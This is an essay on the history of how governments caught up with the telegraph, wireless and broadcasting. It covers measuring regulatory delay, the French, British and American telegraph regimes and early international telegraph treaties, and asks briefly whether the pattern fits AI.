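# How governments caught up with the telegraph, radio and broadcasting, and whether the pattern fits advanced AI

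## The three technologies and how to measure a government's delay

The electric telegraph, wireless telegraphy and radio broadcasting all send messages over long distances almost instantly. They came into public use between the late 1830s and the early 1920s, and each spread before governments had lasting rules for it. Governments had to decide who could run a service, what it could charge, whose messages it had to carry and, once radio arrived, who could transmit on which wavelength. Since 2022 legislators have faced similar questions about artificial intelligence.

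Writers on technology policy use the term "pacing problem" for the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. The business writer Larry Downes stated it as a law in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The quotation appears in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes internet regulation. Testing the claim against a real case requires two dates, one for when the government's delay began and one for when it ended. Choosing them takes some knowledge of how the technologies worked.

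### Pulses on a wire

An electric telegraph is a long circuit with a switch at one end and a coil at the other. When the operator presses the switch, current from a battery runs down the wire and turns the distant coil into a magnet. The magnet pulls an iron lever, which clicks or marks a moving strip of paper. When the operator lets go, the current stops and a spring pulls the lever back. A short press makes a dot and a long press makes a dash. Morse code gives each letter its own pattern, such as one dot for E and one dash for T. Some British instruments used the current to swing a needle left or right and had their own codes.

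The current weakens with distance, so engineers divided long lines into stretches. At the end of each stretch, the faint pulse worked a relay, a switch sensitive enough for a weak current to move. The relay connected a fresh battery to the next stretch, and the message went on at full strength without a clerk handling it.

Telegraph messages stopped at frontiers because each state's network ended there, with its own clerks, charges and working language, though nothing in the physics stopped a pulse from crossing. *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history page by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), describes the joint office that France and the Grand Duchy of Baden set up at Strasbourg in 1852. It had two employees. The French clerk copied an incoming telegram from Paris onto a special form and handed it across the table to the Baden clerk, who translated it into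 German and sent it on. Every such handover took time and risked mistakes, and the two administrations had to agree on tariffs and technical matters before any message could pass. Interconnection is the general name for this kind of arrangement, in which one network or company carries messages that come from another. The same problem came back with wireless, where the two parties were often rival companies.

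### Sparks, wavelengths and interference

Wireless telegraphy sends the same dots and dashes without the wire. In early transmitters, a high voltage builds up across a small gap between two pieces of metal until a spark jumps it. The spark closes the circuit for an instant, and electric charge surges up and down the aerial hundreds of thousands of times a second or more, giving off radio waves. As long as the operator holds the key down, one spark follows another, and a listener at the receiving station hears a buzz in the headphones, short for a dot and long for a dash.

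A radio wave's wavelength is the distance from one crest to the next, and its frequency is the number of crests that pass each second. All radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, so dividing that speed by the wavelength gives the frequency. A wave 360 metres long has a frequency of about 833,000 cycles a second, or 833 kilohertz. Early regulators specified wavelengths in metres, and later ones specified frequencies in kilohertz.

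Some wavelengths were worth much more than others. *Building the Broadcast Band*, by Thomas White (2008), a historian of American radio, credits the Italian wireless pioneer Guglielmo Marconi with discovering that longer waves follow the curve of the earth. The longer the wave, the farther a signal of a given power travels, and it travels farther still over the sea. For about 25 years, range was the main thing that made a wavelength desirable, so most users crowded towards the long ones.

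A receiver picks out one station by tuning. Its circuit responds strongly to waves at one frequency, much as a swing builds up height only if the pushes come in time with it. Interference occurs when two stations transmit on the same frequency. The receiver adds their signals together and cannot separate them, so the dots of one message fall into the gaps of the other and neither makes sense. Spark transmitters made interference worse than it had to be. Each spark gives a burst of waves that dies away quickly, and such a short burst spreads its energy over a range of frequencies around the intended one. A powerful spark station could therefore spoil reception for neighbours who had tuned to a different frequency.

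Stations that send speech also interfere with each other because each one transmits a steady wave, and two steady waves that differ slightly in frequency combine to make a tone at the difference between them. Stations one kilohertz apart produce an audible whistle of 1,000 cycles a second. The equipment of the early 1920s could not keep stations on exactly the same frequency. White quotes the memoir of Credo Fitch Harris of WHAS, a station in Louisville, Kentucky, where a government inspector came every four or five months and marked the proper setting on the transmitter's dial in pencil. Harris reckoned that the station stayed within five or ten metres of its 360-metre wavelength, as long as no janitor rubbed out the mark. Ten metres either way is a range of about 810 to 855 kilohertz.

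Radio stations can avoid interfering with each other by using different frequencies, operating far apart or at lower power, or taking turns. Each method needs someone to decide who gets what, and regulators do this in two steps. Allocation reserves a band of frequencies for a type of use, such as ships or government stations. Assignment gives one station its frequency. A country can allocate bands without assigning frequencies, in which case stations of each type can transmit lawfully in their band but have no protection from interference by others in it.

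### One receiver or anyone who listens

A telegram has an addressee, and so does a wireless message from a ship to a port, though any receiver in range can overhear the wireless message. Engineers call this point-to-point sending. Broadcasting means sending to anyone who cares to listen. White quotes an American government catalogue of 1913 that explained the then unfamiliar word as a message "fired out into the illimitable ether" for whoever has the apparatus to pick it up.

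Radio messages and broadcasts use the same waves, and a broadcaster can ruin a ship's signal as easily as another ship can. Two wireless operators can cope with interference by listening before they send, agreeing to shift to another wavelength, or asking for a repeat, but a family at home can do none of this. It needs the station to be at a known place on the dial at a known hour, with no other station there. A broadcaster also has no list of listeners and no obvious way to charge them, so somebody has to settle who pays for the programmes.

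Broadcasting came later than wireless telegraphy because speech needs a continuous wave, whose strength the transmitter can vary in step with the sound. The fading pulses from a spark transmitter carry speech badly. White dates the practical solution, the vacuum tube transmitter, to just before the First World War.

### The response gap

The response gap is the time between a start point and an end point. Both have to be stated, because there are at least three reasonable choices for each.

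A government's delay can be measured from three starting points. The first is the date of the first public service, which is usually on record, but counting from it includes years when hardly anyone used the technology. The second is the start of mass growth, which is closer to when a legislature should have been paying attention, but someone has to decide how much growth is enough. The third is the first recognised harm or conflict. This favours governments most, because it excludes any years in which harm went unnoticed.

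A government's delay can be measured up to the first binding rule, meaning the first law or treaty made for the technology that lets an authority punish or exclude someone who breaks it. Speeches, voluntary codes and old statutes that courts stretch to cover a new device do not count. A later end point is a working regulator, a body with the legal power, staff and information to apply the rules. An agency can exist for years without one of these. The latest end point is a settled regime, a set of rules and a regulator that lasted at least ten years without being replaced. People can recognise a settled regime only in hindsight, and no arrangement that a government has made for AI since 2022 is old enough to qualify.

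An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company starts carrying parcels by small airship in year 1. In year 9 the number of airships begins to double every year. In year 11 two of them collide over a city. In year 13 parliament passes a law that fines anyone who flies without a licence. In year 17 an inspectorate opens with the power to ground airships and the staff and flight records to use it. In year 21 a new act replaces the whole arrangement and stays in force for decades.

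| Start of the clock | To first binding rule (year 13) | To working regulator (year 17) | To settled regime (year 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public service (year 1) | 12 years | 16 years | 20 years |
| Start of mass growth (year 9) | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| First recognised harm (year 11) | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |

A government's delay depends on which events it is measured between, so a minister and a critic could truthfully give figures of two years and twenty years for the same government. For the same reason, a comparison between technologies is misleading if it measures one delay from the first service and the other from the first accident. The delay can also be negative, when a government makes its rule before the service opens.

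How long a gap lasted is a separate question from what closed it. A trigger is an event or pressure after which a stalled response became a law, treaty or institution. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, often a disaster, that moves a known problem to the top of the political agenda. The airship collision looks like a focusing event, but the dates alone cannot show that it caused the licensing law. A ministry might have had the bill ready in year 10, and finding out would require reading the drafts and debates.

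### Ogburn's cultural lag

The standard academic term for law trailing behind machinery is cultural lag, which the Columbia sociologist William Ogburn described in *Social Change* (1922). The book divides a society's inheritance into material culture (houses, factories, machines) and adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. Ogburn argued that these parts change at different speeds. When material culture changes first, adaptive culture often stays as it was for years, and the lag is the period in which people live under rules that suited the old conditions. Ogburn did not offer this as a universal law, since adaptive culture could in principle change first or at the same time, but that would take a very high degree of planning and prediction.

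Ogburn tried to measure one lag properly, and also had trouble choosing the dates. The case was workmen's compensation, laws that pay injured workers without their having to sue. The end date was fairly clear, because American states adopted such laws in a rush after 1910, and Ogburn put the change at about 1915. For the start there were no early accident statistics, so Ogburn estimated from the growth of railways, coal, iron and industrial employment that the laws were needed by some point between 1850 and 1870. Ogburn put the lag at "about a half-century", though the dates allow anything from 45 to 65 years. The lag is also measured from when the law *ought* to have changed, whereas a response gap starts with something that happened. When a law ought to have changed is a judgement, and Ogburn admitted that such questions can come down to opinion.

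Ogburn also listed reasons for delay that are specific enough to look for in a historical record. Sometimes nobody has yet thought of a suitable rule, though that doesn't explain the delay in workers' compensation, which Germany had in 1884. Sometimes the legislative process is slow, as when most American state legislatures met only every two years. And often one class needs the change, but the whole society has to enact it and some of its richer members have to pay for it.

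### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the difficulty arises when people decide whether to control a technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the central passages. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what they are and still be able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow." Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see the problems, but roads, industries and habits had grown up around the car and would have to change with it. Collingridge called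 this entrenchment.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo, though some readers take his dilemma as an argument for strict control at the outset. His remedies include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that the literature on responsible innovation cites the dilemma far more often than it engages with these remedies. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much of that spending is worthwhile.

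The dilemma is also vague about time. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and Croy asks whether an electric car in 1990 counts as a new technology when so much was already known about cars. Timing matters for any test because the dilemma applies only if control becomes difficult before the harm is known. If the harm is known first, a government could act easily for a period, and a delay in that period needs another explanation.

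*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, draws on several decades of environmental and safety regulation to argue that such periods are common, because new technologies often cause harm through mechanisms people already understand. For example, anyone who understood tuning could have predicted interference between radio stations before the second one opened. But knowing the physics was not enough to predict who would own the stations or how listeners would pay for them.

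## The telegraph within countries, 1837 to 1910: state monopoly, state purchase and private monopoly

By 1870 the state ran the telegraph in almost every industrial country. The United States and Canada were the only major industrial nations that still left it largely in private hands, according to *Postal Enterprise* (Kielbowicz, 2000), a history of the American post office's ventures into new services. France had reserved signalling to the state before it had any electric lines. Britain let companies build the network and then bought them out. In the United States, Congress paid for the first line and then gave it up, and one private company later took over nearly the whole industry.

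### France: a monopoly older than the electric telegraph

The French state had run a telegraph for half a century before it used electricity. Claude Chappe's optical telegraph was a chain of towers, each with a mast that carried jointed arms. An operator watched the next tower through a telescope and relayed each signal by using ropes and pulleys to copy the position of its arms. Each pair of signals gave a page and a line in a codebook of 92 pages with 92 lines each, which held 8,464 words and phrases. According to the Musée de La Poste, the French postal museum, operators did not know what they were sending because only the directors of the line could decode it. The first line opened between Paris and Lille in 1794. By 1838 a message took three hours to get from Paris to Toulon, compared with a week by post horse, but fog, heavy rain and darkness stopped the service.

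The government kept this network for its own messages and rarely let private people use it. *The First Telecom Scam* (2025), a blog post, describes how the brothers François and Joseph Blanc, bankers in Bordeaux, used it from 1834 to 1836 by bribing telegraph staff. News from the Paris stock exchange normally took about four days to reach Bordeaux, so anyone there who had it sooner could trade on it. When the market moved in an agreed way, an associate in Paris sent a package by the fastest coach to the telegraph office at Tours, which lay just beyond a station near Paris where officials checked the traffic. Bribed staff then put the news on the line, and the operators further on copied the signal like any other.

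On 2 May 1837 France made it a crime to transmit signals from one place to another without authorisation, whether by telegraph machines or by any other means. Offenders faced a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs, and the court had to order their posts and machines destroyed.

The dates and wording of this law suggest that it was a response more to private telegraph lines than to the bankers' fraud, although the Musée de La Poste presents it as a response to the fraud. After the revolution of 1830, some people assumed that they were free to set up their own telegraphs. Whether the state should allow this was already in dispute in 1833, a year before the bribery on the Bordeaux line began, so the scandal cannot have started the argument. Opinion was divided, and the law passed only after the minister of the interior pressed hard for it, though the scandal probably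 helped his case. The penalties also suit a private line better, since the Blancs had used the state's towers and had none of their own for a court to pull down. A prosecutor could perhaps have stretched the words "any other means" to cover a signal slipped into official traffic, but the offence is unauthorised sending, and the law does not mention bribing telegraph staff.

France opened its first electric line, from Paris to Rouen, in 1845 and another to Lille the next year, both for official use. The public in Britain and the United States could already send telegrams. *De la télégraphie électrique mise au service du public*, a French pamphlet on opening the telegraph to the public, began with the examples of those two countries. In Britain even the government sent its messages through a private company, which was contrary to French law and official habit. Nobody in the French government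 proposed giving up the state's lines, so the question was whether to let the public use them. In 1849 the interior minister, Jules Dufaure, told the Legislative Assembly that private use would be no more dangerous than the railways, provided that the administration kept the sole right to transmit and could suspend the service whenever public order seemed at risk.

The law of 29 November 1850 followed that reasoning closely. From 1 March 1851, anyone who could prove their identity could send a telegram over the state's lines. The sender had to date and sign the message and write it legibly in ordinary, intelligible language, which ruled out private codes. A clerk copied the full text into a register. The director of the office could refuse a message in the interest of public order or good morals, and a sender who objected could appeal to the interior ministry in Paris or to the prefect elsewhere.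 If the director at the destination thought a message might disturb the peace, the authorities could delay or stop its delivery. The government could suspend private messages on one line or on all of them, and official traffic always went first. A telegraph official who broke the secrecy of a message faced prison.

The service was expensive. Twenty words cost 3 francs plus 12 centimes for every ten kilometres, so sending them 500 kilometres cost 9 francs, and each additional ten words raised the price by a quarter. According to the Musée de La Poste, its first users were businessmen following the stock exchange, merchants and news agencies. The interior ministry ran the telegraph separately from the post until a new ministry of posts and telegraphs combined the two in 1879. By 1900 the French were sending 36 million telegrams a year.

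### Britain: private companies and the case against them

British telegraphy began as a business that served the railways. William Fothergill Cooke and Charles Wheatstone demonstrated their telegraph to railway directors in London in July 1837, and the first public line opened between London and Gosport in 1845. The Electric Telegraph Company, established by Act of Parliament in 1846, bought up inventors' patents and had no competitors for several years. From early on, a secretary of state could seize the company's telegraphs in a crisis for a week at a time, with compensation based on an average week's profit. Otherwise the government intervened little as the network grew, according to BT Archives' *Private Telegraph Companies* (2007).

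Rival companies entered the market from 1850. The United Kingdom Electric Telegraph Company opened in 1860 with a flat charge of one shilling for twenty words at any distance, modelled on the penny post. The London District Telegraph Company strung its wires from roof to roof to avoid the cost of burying them. Prices fell, and the number of public messages grew from just under 65,000 in 1850 to about a hundred times that number in 1868.

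In 1863 Parliament passed an Act setting general rules for telegraph lines, which covered the companies' rights to run wires along roads and streets and across other people's property. BT Archives dates the Act to 1864, but the UK Parliament's *Telegraph Act 1868* cites it by its 1863 number and carries over its provisions. Under the Act, the companies still decided what to charge and which towns to serve, and most of the complaints were about those decisions.

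Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had been campaigning for state purchase since 1856. *The British State Telegraphs* (Meyer, 1907) lists their complaints: charges were too high, messages were often late, many districts had no service, and in many places the office was far from the business quarter and closed for much of the day. Businesses also complained of errors. In 1865 the companies gave the campaign a new grievance by jointly withdrawing the shilling rate that had applied between certain large cities since 1861. By 1868 a twenty-word message cost one shilling up to 100 miles, one shilling and sixpence up to 200 miles, and two shillings beyond that.

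Newspapers also complained about the telegraph companies, which gathered news as well as carrying it. Editors had to take what the companies supplied. Francis Finlay of *The Northern Whig*, a Belfast paper, told a parliamentary committee that the companies had used their power in "a despotic and arbitrary manner".

### Scudamore's campaign

In September 1865 the Postmaster General asked Frank Ives Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, to report on whether the Post Office could run the telegraphs. In July 1866 Scudamore recommended that the state buy them, and he spent the next three years campaigning for the purchase. He was the government's chief witness in Parliament and supplied nearly all its figures. The Chancellor of the Exchequer said in 1868 that Scudamore might be called the author of the bill.

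Scudamore's main argument was that too few people used the telegraph. Its regular customers were stockbrokers, shipping agents, bookmakers and dealers in perishable goods. Small shopkeepers did not use it to order stock, nor families to send everyday messages. In 1866 Belgium sent one telegram for every 37 letters and Switzerland one for every 69, while the United Kingdom sent one for every 121. Britain had one telegraph office for every 13,000 people, and Scudamore promised one for every 6,000. He also promised a flat rate of a shilling, which would probably drop to sixpence within two or three years.

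Scudamore cited countries with state telegraphs as evidence that cheap telegrams would pay. Belgium had cut its charge by a third in 1863, and the number of telegrams rose by 80 per cent. It halved the charge in 1866, and the number rose by 85 per cent. Demand responded to price, but that doesn't show the service made money. After the second cut, Belgium earned about 7 per cent less revenue for nearly twice the work. Meyer found that the annual return on the Belgian system's capital fell from an average of 36.8 per cent in its first years to 2.8 per cent in 1866 to 1869. Any profit came from foreign messages and messages in transit, which were cheaper to handle and still carried high charges. Inland telegrams, the kind Scudamore wanted to multiply, ran at a loss. Meyer opposed public ownership and wrote his book as a warning to Americans, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his views.

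The petitions to Parliament show who cared about the bill. A parliamentary agent sorted them by type, and *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* (Perry, 1980) reports the count from Post Office records.

| Petitioners | Against purchase | For changes to the private system | For purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 329 | 2 | 0 |
| Telegraph companies | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Railways | 10 | 0 | 0 |
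| Miscellaneous | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 0 | 0 | 297 |
| Public bodies | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| Chambers of commerce | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| General public | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 356 | 8 | 417 |

The totals for and against are close. Shareholders sent more than nine in ten of the petitions against, and newspapers sent about seven in ten of those in favour. Only 24 came from the general public, although the Post Office's case rested on the ordinary families who did not yet use the telegraph. Ogburn remarked that one class often needs a change that the whole society must enact. This fits the chambers of commerce and the newspapers well, though the newspapers, unlike most such classes, could also publish their case daily.

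### What Parliament bought

The Telegraph Act 1868 became law on 31 July. It allowed the Postmaster General to buy the inland telegraph companies and gave the companies the right, in certain circumstances, to make him buy them. It also provided for contracts with the railways, whose stations and tracks the wires used, and let him make special agreements with newspaper proprietors. A second Act, of 9 August 1869, made inland telegraphy a state monopoly, though companies and individuals could keep wires for their own use. Overseas cables stayed outside the monopoly. The Post Office took over on 5 February 1870. Meyer later counted the telephone and wireless telegraphy among the inventions that the 1869 monopoly turned out to cover.

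The price of each company was twenty times its net profit for the year that ended on 30 June 1868. BT Archives records the criticism that nobody yet knew what that profit would be and that the companies could manipulate it. A company that put off £100 of repairs in that year would receive £2,000 more. The companies had in fact cut maintenance and stopped expanding after the debate on purchase began in 1866, which accounts for part of the rise in their profits. Some of this restraint need not have been manipulation, because a company that expects to be sold has little reason to build new lines.

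The estimated cost kept rising while Parliament deliberated. Meyer puts the government's first estimate at $15 million to $20 million, about £3 million to £4 million. By 1869 it had reached £6,715,000, partly because the first estimate had left out the railways' telegraphs and several small firms. The final capital cost was £10,880,571. About £7.8 million went to 13 telegraph companies and more than 30 railways, £2.1 million to extending the network and £940,000 to pension settlements.

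Meyer blames electoral politics. Both parties had committed to purchase before anyone examined Scudamore's figures closely, and Disraeli's government did not want to face the 1868 election without a bill. To get one passed, it conceded almost everything the telegraph companies, railways and newspapers asked for. Yet even Meyer does not blame the later losses on the price, which was within the $40 million to $50 million that ministers had said they could afford.

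The losses came from running the service. Scudamore had forecast that operating expenses would take 51 to 56 per cent of revenue, but on average they took more than 92.5 per cent. Perry points to an "absurdly low" rate for press telegrams and to a staff much larger and better paid than the companies' had been, though it also ran a larger network. The system covered its costs around 1880, but the House of Commons then overrode the government and cut the charge almost in half. The system later came close to breaking even again, but wage increases in the 1890s, which Meyer attributes to pressure from postal unions on members of Parliament, prevented it. In the financial year 1900–01 the telegraphs lost £237,641, and interest on the stock issued for the purchase added £294,860.

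Some supporters changed their minds early. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued for a state telegraph in 1867, partly because nobody accused the Post Office of waste, but published a much gloomier assessment in 1875. That year Sir Stafford Northcote, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, said the promises made at the time of purchase had been delusive.

The Post Office did better on access. By 1874 it had more than 3,600 telegraph offices, including many in rural areas where the companies had seen no profit. Scudamore regarded the social and commercial benefits as the main purpose and profit as secondary. But he had also assured a select committee that the telegraphs would pay for themselves from the start, and Parliament voted for the purchase on that assurance.

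### The United States: Congress builds a line and gives it up

American telegraphy started with public money. In 1837 the Secretary of the Treasury called for proposals for a telegraph system, assuming it would belong to the Post Office. Samuel Morse submitted a plan and compared it to the mail, but Congress voted no funds. It reconsidered in March 1843 and gave Morse $30,000 for a demonstration line between Washington and Baltimore, which carried its first message in 1844. Morse wanted the government to control the telegraph, perhaps with some regulated private competition, and feared private abuse of it more than official abuse.

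Cave Johnson, the Postmaster General, agreed. He warned Congress that a privately owned telegraph would take much of the Post Office's most important business within a few years, and in 1845 and 1846 he recommended that the government keep and extend the line. A House committee reported in 1845 that the Constitution's clause on post offices gave Congress enough authority to do so. It also warned that private owners could profit from news before it reached the public by other channels, much as the Blancs had.

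Congress declined, and in 1847 the line passed into private hands. Kielbowicz records a sale to the Magnetic Telegraph Company, while some other accounts describe a lease. He attributes the decision mostly to circumstances at the time. The Post Office was in deficit, and between April and October 1845 the line took in only about $400 against $4,000 in expenses. A line that stopped at Baltimore was unlikely to attract much trade, and many senators did not see that extending it to New York might have made it profitable. Quarrels between Morse and his partners, one of them a member of Congress, also hurt the proposal.

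Collingridge's dilemma only partly describes this decision. Congress had a clear early warning of what private control might mean, when keeping the telegraph under government control would have cost little. But it lacked good evidence that the service could ever cover its costs, and the short line it had built was a poor test of that.

### Western Union and the Telegraph Act of 1866

Private companies then built lines quickly, many of them small and short of capital. Business customers complained that competition was wasteful and prevented uninterrupted service over long distances. In 1857 the leading firms divided the country into six territories and agreed not to compete in one another's, in what they called the "Treaty of the Six Nations". Mergers followed. Western Union, which had started in 1851 and grown by buying small Midwestern lines, came out of the Civil War strong enough to absorb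 its two main rivals in 1866. Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation* puts Western Union's share of the business above 90 per cent by that year. The company was closely allied with the Associated Press, the news agency that supplied the country's papers, and contemporaries called the pair "a double-headed monopoly".

Congress passed the Telegraph Act on 24 July 1866. The US Supreme Court's *Pensacola Telegraph Company v. Western Union Telegraph Company*, an 1877 judgment, prints the whole text, which has four short sections:

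- Any telegraph company organised under a state's laws could build lines across federal public land, along post roads (the routes that carried the mail) and over or under navigable waters. It could take stone and timber from public land and claim up to forty acres of it for each station, with stations at least fifteen miles apart.
- Government telegrams had priority over all others, at rates that the Postmaster General set each year.
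- A company could not transfer these privileges to another company. After five years the United States could buy the lines and property of any company that had accepted them. Five appraisers would set the price. The Postmaster General would choose two, the company two, and those four would choose the fifth.
- A company had to file a written acceptance of these terms before it could use the privileges.

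Western Union accepted the Act's terms in June 1867 and had little to fear from them. The rate control covered only the government's own messages, so the company could charge the public what it liked. The Act did not undo the recent mergers, and it did not require Western Union to carry competitors' messages or end its arrangements with the Associated Press. The right to build was no use to a rival that could not raise the money for a long-distance network and win customers from one that already reached everywhere. Nor did that right extend to private land, where a company still needed the owner's agreement. Congress never used its power to purchase, and if it had, Western Union's shareholders would have received an appraised price.

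The Act did override the states, and Western Union benefited from this too. Florida had given the small Pensacola Telegraph Company the exclusive right to run telegraphs in two counties. In 1874 Western Union obtained a right of way from a railroad there and started building, and the Pensacola company sued to stop it. The Supreme Court ruled that Florida's grant conflicted with the Act of 1866 and could not keep out a company that had accepted the Act's terms. It held that Congress's powers over commerce and the post "keep pace with the progress of the country" and so cover means unknown when the Constitution was written, including the telegraph. The court did not decide whether Congress could make the telegraph part of the postal service and exclude everyone else.

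Historians disagree about how much the Act achieved. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, grants that the Act is easy to dismiss as a weak compromise. He argues that the debate behind it was bolder, because within months of the monopoly's appearance members of Congress proposed to regulate charges, promote competition or buy Western Union's lines. One senator called such measures an "entering wedge". In Wolff's view, Western Union also conceded, by accepting the Act, that the federal government had a legitimate interest in how the company served the public.

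Honsowetz, in *Impact of Federal Preemption on Competition in the United States Telegraph Market*, makes a stronger claim for the Act, arguing that it worked as a national charter, which let a company from any state build anywhere in the country, and that it outlawed contracts that had shut rivals out of rights of way. The Act's four sections do not mention contracts, so the ban presumably comes from the right to build along post roads, which by law included every railroad. Honsowetz shows that rivals used the Act to enter the market and compete with Western Union, and concludes that it "likely increased competition". This is good evidence that the Act removed one barrier, but weaker evidence that Western Union lost its monopoly, since a company can face new entrants and still dominate, and reformers were still complaining of Western Union's exclusive railroad contracts years later.

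Blondheim is less concerned with the number of competing lines than with Congress's debate, which ran for more than a generation after the Civil War, over how to regulate a powerful private medium without abridging the freedom of the press. Few Americans ever sent a telegram, but almost everyone who could read a newspaper read telegraphic news from the Associated Press. The three historians therefore disagree less than they seem to. Honsowetz's evidence on market entry could be right even if Wolff and Blondheim are right that the Act's main consequences were political.

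### A hundred bills and a rate law

Congress had kept its option to buy, and reformers spent half a century urging it to do so. Hochfelder (2000), in *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement in Great Britain and the United States*, finds that British nationalisation gave them a rallying point and a rationale. Members introduced at least a hundred bills for a postal telegraph before 1900, and committees reported in favour of some government role in the business at least twelve times between 1870 and 1896.

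The reformers' complaints resembled the British ones but put more emphasis on private power. Western Union gave large discounts to commercial customers and charged individuals so much that social messages made up less than 5 per cent of its traffic. Farmers' organisations, and later the Populist party, argued that telegraphy was a natural monopoly, a business that works best as a single system. They wanted it publicly owned because a private owner could use its control of market information to favour some traders over others. Most postmasters general after 1870 supported public ownership, and the Post Office Department collected figures on foreign state telegraphs to help make the case.

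None of the bills became law. Kielbowicz describes several ways Western Union kept its allies. It gave free telegraph privileges to legislators and other influential people. Its contracts with the leading press association tied many newspapers to its interests, whereas the British press of 1868 had wanted the telegraph companies gone. Western Union also prompted newspaper stories, under a London dateline, about the troubles of the British takeover. These stories had a factual basis, since the Post Office telegraphs were running deficits.

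The telephone finally prompted Congress to regulate charges. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, had been buying independent rivals since 1907 and had acquired a controlling interest in Western Union. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that oversaw railroad rates, jurisdiction over interstate telegraph, telephone and cable rates.

The new law also weakened the case for public ownership. In 1913 Representative David Lewis and the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, began work on a bill to buy the country's telegraph and telephone lines. AT&T responded with a publicity campaign and agreed to give up Western Union. Democrats who had backed the plan then decided that the commission's supervision was enough reform for the time being. In 1918 Congress put Burleson's Post Office in charge of the lines as a war measure. Charges went up, workers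 went on strike, and Congress returned the lines to their owners after a year.

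## The telegraph across borders, 1849 to 1884

A state that owned its telegraph could set prices and procedures only within its own borders. The Strasbourg office of 1852, staffed by French and Baden clerks, existed for that reason. Language was one difficulty there, and another was that France used its own type of telegraph instrument instead of Morse's until 1854. Balbi, Calvo and colleagues, in *Bringing together the two large electric currents that divide Europe*, quote a Swiss government report, according to which clerks had to copy out messages wherever the French system met another network.

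High prices were the other difficulty. Carsten Tank Nielsen, the head of the Norwegian telegraph, described the old arrangements in an 1885 speech that appears in ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015). Administrations kept domestic charges low and tried to balance their budgets by charging as much as they could for foreign messages and for messages in transit between two other countries. Each country also applied its domestic rules to messages passing through. Nielsen called this intolerable, especially for a country like Norway, on the edge of Europe.

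### From Prussia's treaties to two unions

Prussia began the treaty-making because its territory lay in separate pieces. To connect Berlin with the kingdom's borders in 1848, it had to sign fifteen conventions with other German states for the right to run wires across their land.

On 3 October 1849 Prussia and Austria signed the first treaty to link the telegraphs of two countries. Their line ran beside the railway from Berlin to Vienna, with a shared station at Oderberg on the Austrian side of the frontier. A wire could carry only one message at a time, so the treaty had to set an order of priority. Government messages went first, then railway messages, then those from the public. Telegrams from Austria had priority on even dates and telegrams from Prussia on odd ones. The negotiators based the treaty's general form on existing postal treaties, which also dealt with handovers at the border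 and the charges for them.

Separate treaties between every pair of states soon become unmanageable, since twenty states would need 190. Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony took the first step beyond two-state treaties on 25 July 1850 by founding the Austro-German Telegraph Union at Dresden. Each member remained free to run its domestic service as it liked, but for international messages they agreed on common office hours, a length of 20 to 100 words, and charges based on word count and distance. They also agreed to revise the treaty at regular conferences, because the technology was still changing, and they let other German states join.

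At the first of those conferences, in Vienna in 1851, the members decided to join their lines and use Morse instruments on all of them, so that a message could cross a frontier without a clerk copying it. France was outside the union and had different instruments, which is presumably why Strasbourg still needed its two clerks in 1852.

In October 1852 France, Belgium and Prussia, which signed for the whole German union, met in Paris and agreed to build direct lines across their frontiers too. Their convention gave everyone the right to use the international service, and senders paid at the office where the message started. It guaranteed the secrecy of telegrams and a refund if one went astray or arrived unduly late. Only governments could use cipher. France had opened its own lines to private senders the year before, on similar terms.

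When the three states met again in Berlin in 1855, France and Belgium wanted lower charges and Prussia refused. Its delegate said he had no mandate from the German union to agree to them and that the German network was not developed enough. Fari (2015), in *The Formative Years of the Telegraph Union*, finds the second reason hard to believe, because Prussia's network was among the most advanced in Europe. France then called its own conference, and in December 1855 Belgium, France, Sardinia, Spain and Switzerland founded what historians call the West European Telegraph Union.

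The western members copied most of their convention from the one France, Belgium and Prussia had just signed, and discussed keeping the same article numbers. They adopted Morse instruments for international messages. They also made long-distance messages cheaper by enlarging the zones used to set charges. The first zone now reached 100 kilometres instead of 80 and the second 250 instead of 200, so a message sent 90 kilometres was charged at the first-zone rate instead of the second.

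### Three conventions for one telegram

The German union made its most lasting contribution at Stuttgart in 1857, when its members divided their rules into two documents. The convention held the rules that were unlikely to change, such as those on the legal relations between the states and the way they set charges. Technical and operating rules went into separate regulations. Changing the convention required diplomats with authority to bind their governments, but members could amend the regulations to cover a new instrument or procedure without renegotiating the convention.

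Two more conventions followed in 1858. In June, Belgium, France and Prussia signed one at Brussels that allowed numbers in commercial telegrams and let states refuse any message they thought contrary to good morals or dangerous to public security. Eleven more states had joined it by 1861, among them Russia and Turkey. On 1 September, the western union signed another at Berne that repeated almost all of the Brussels terms, and the German union joined the Berne convention in 1859.

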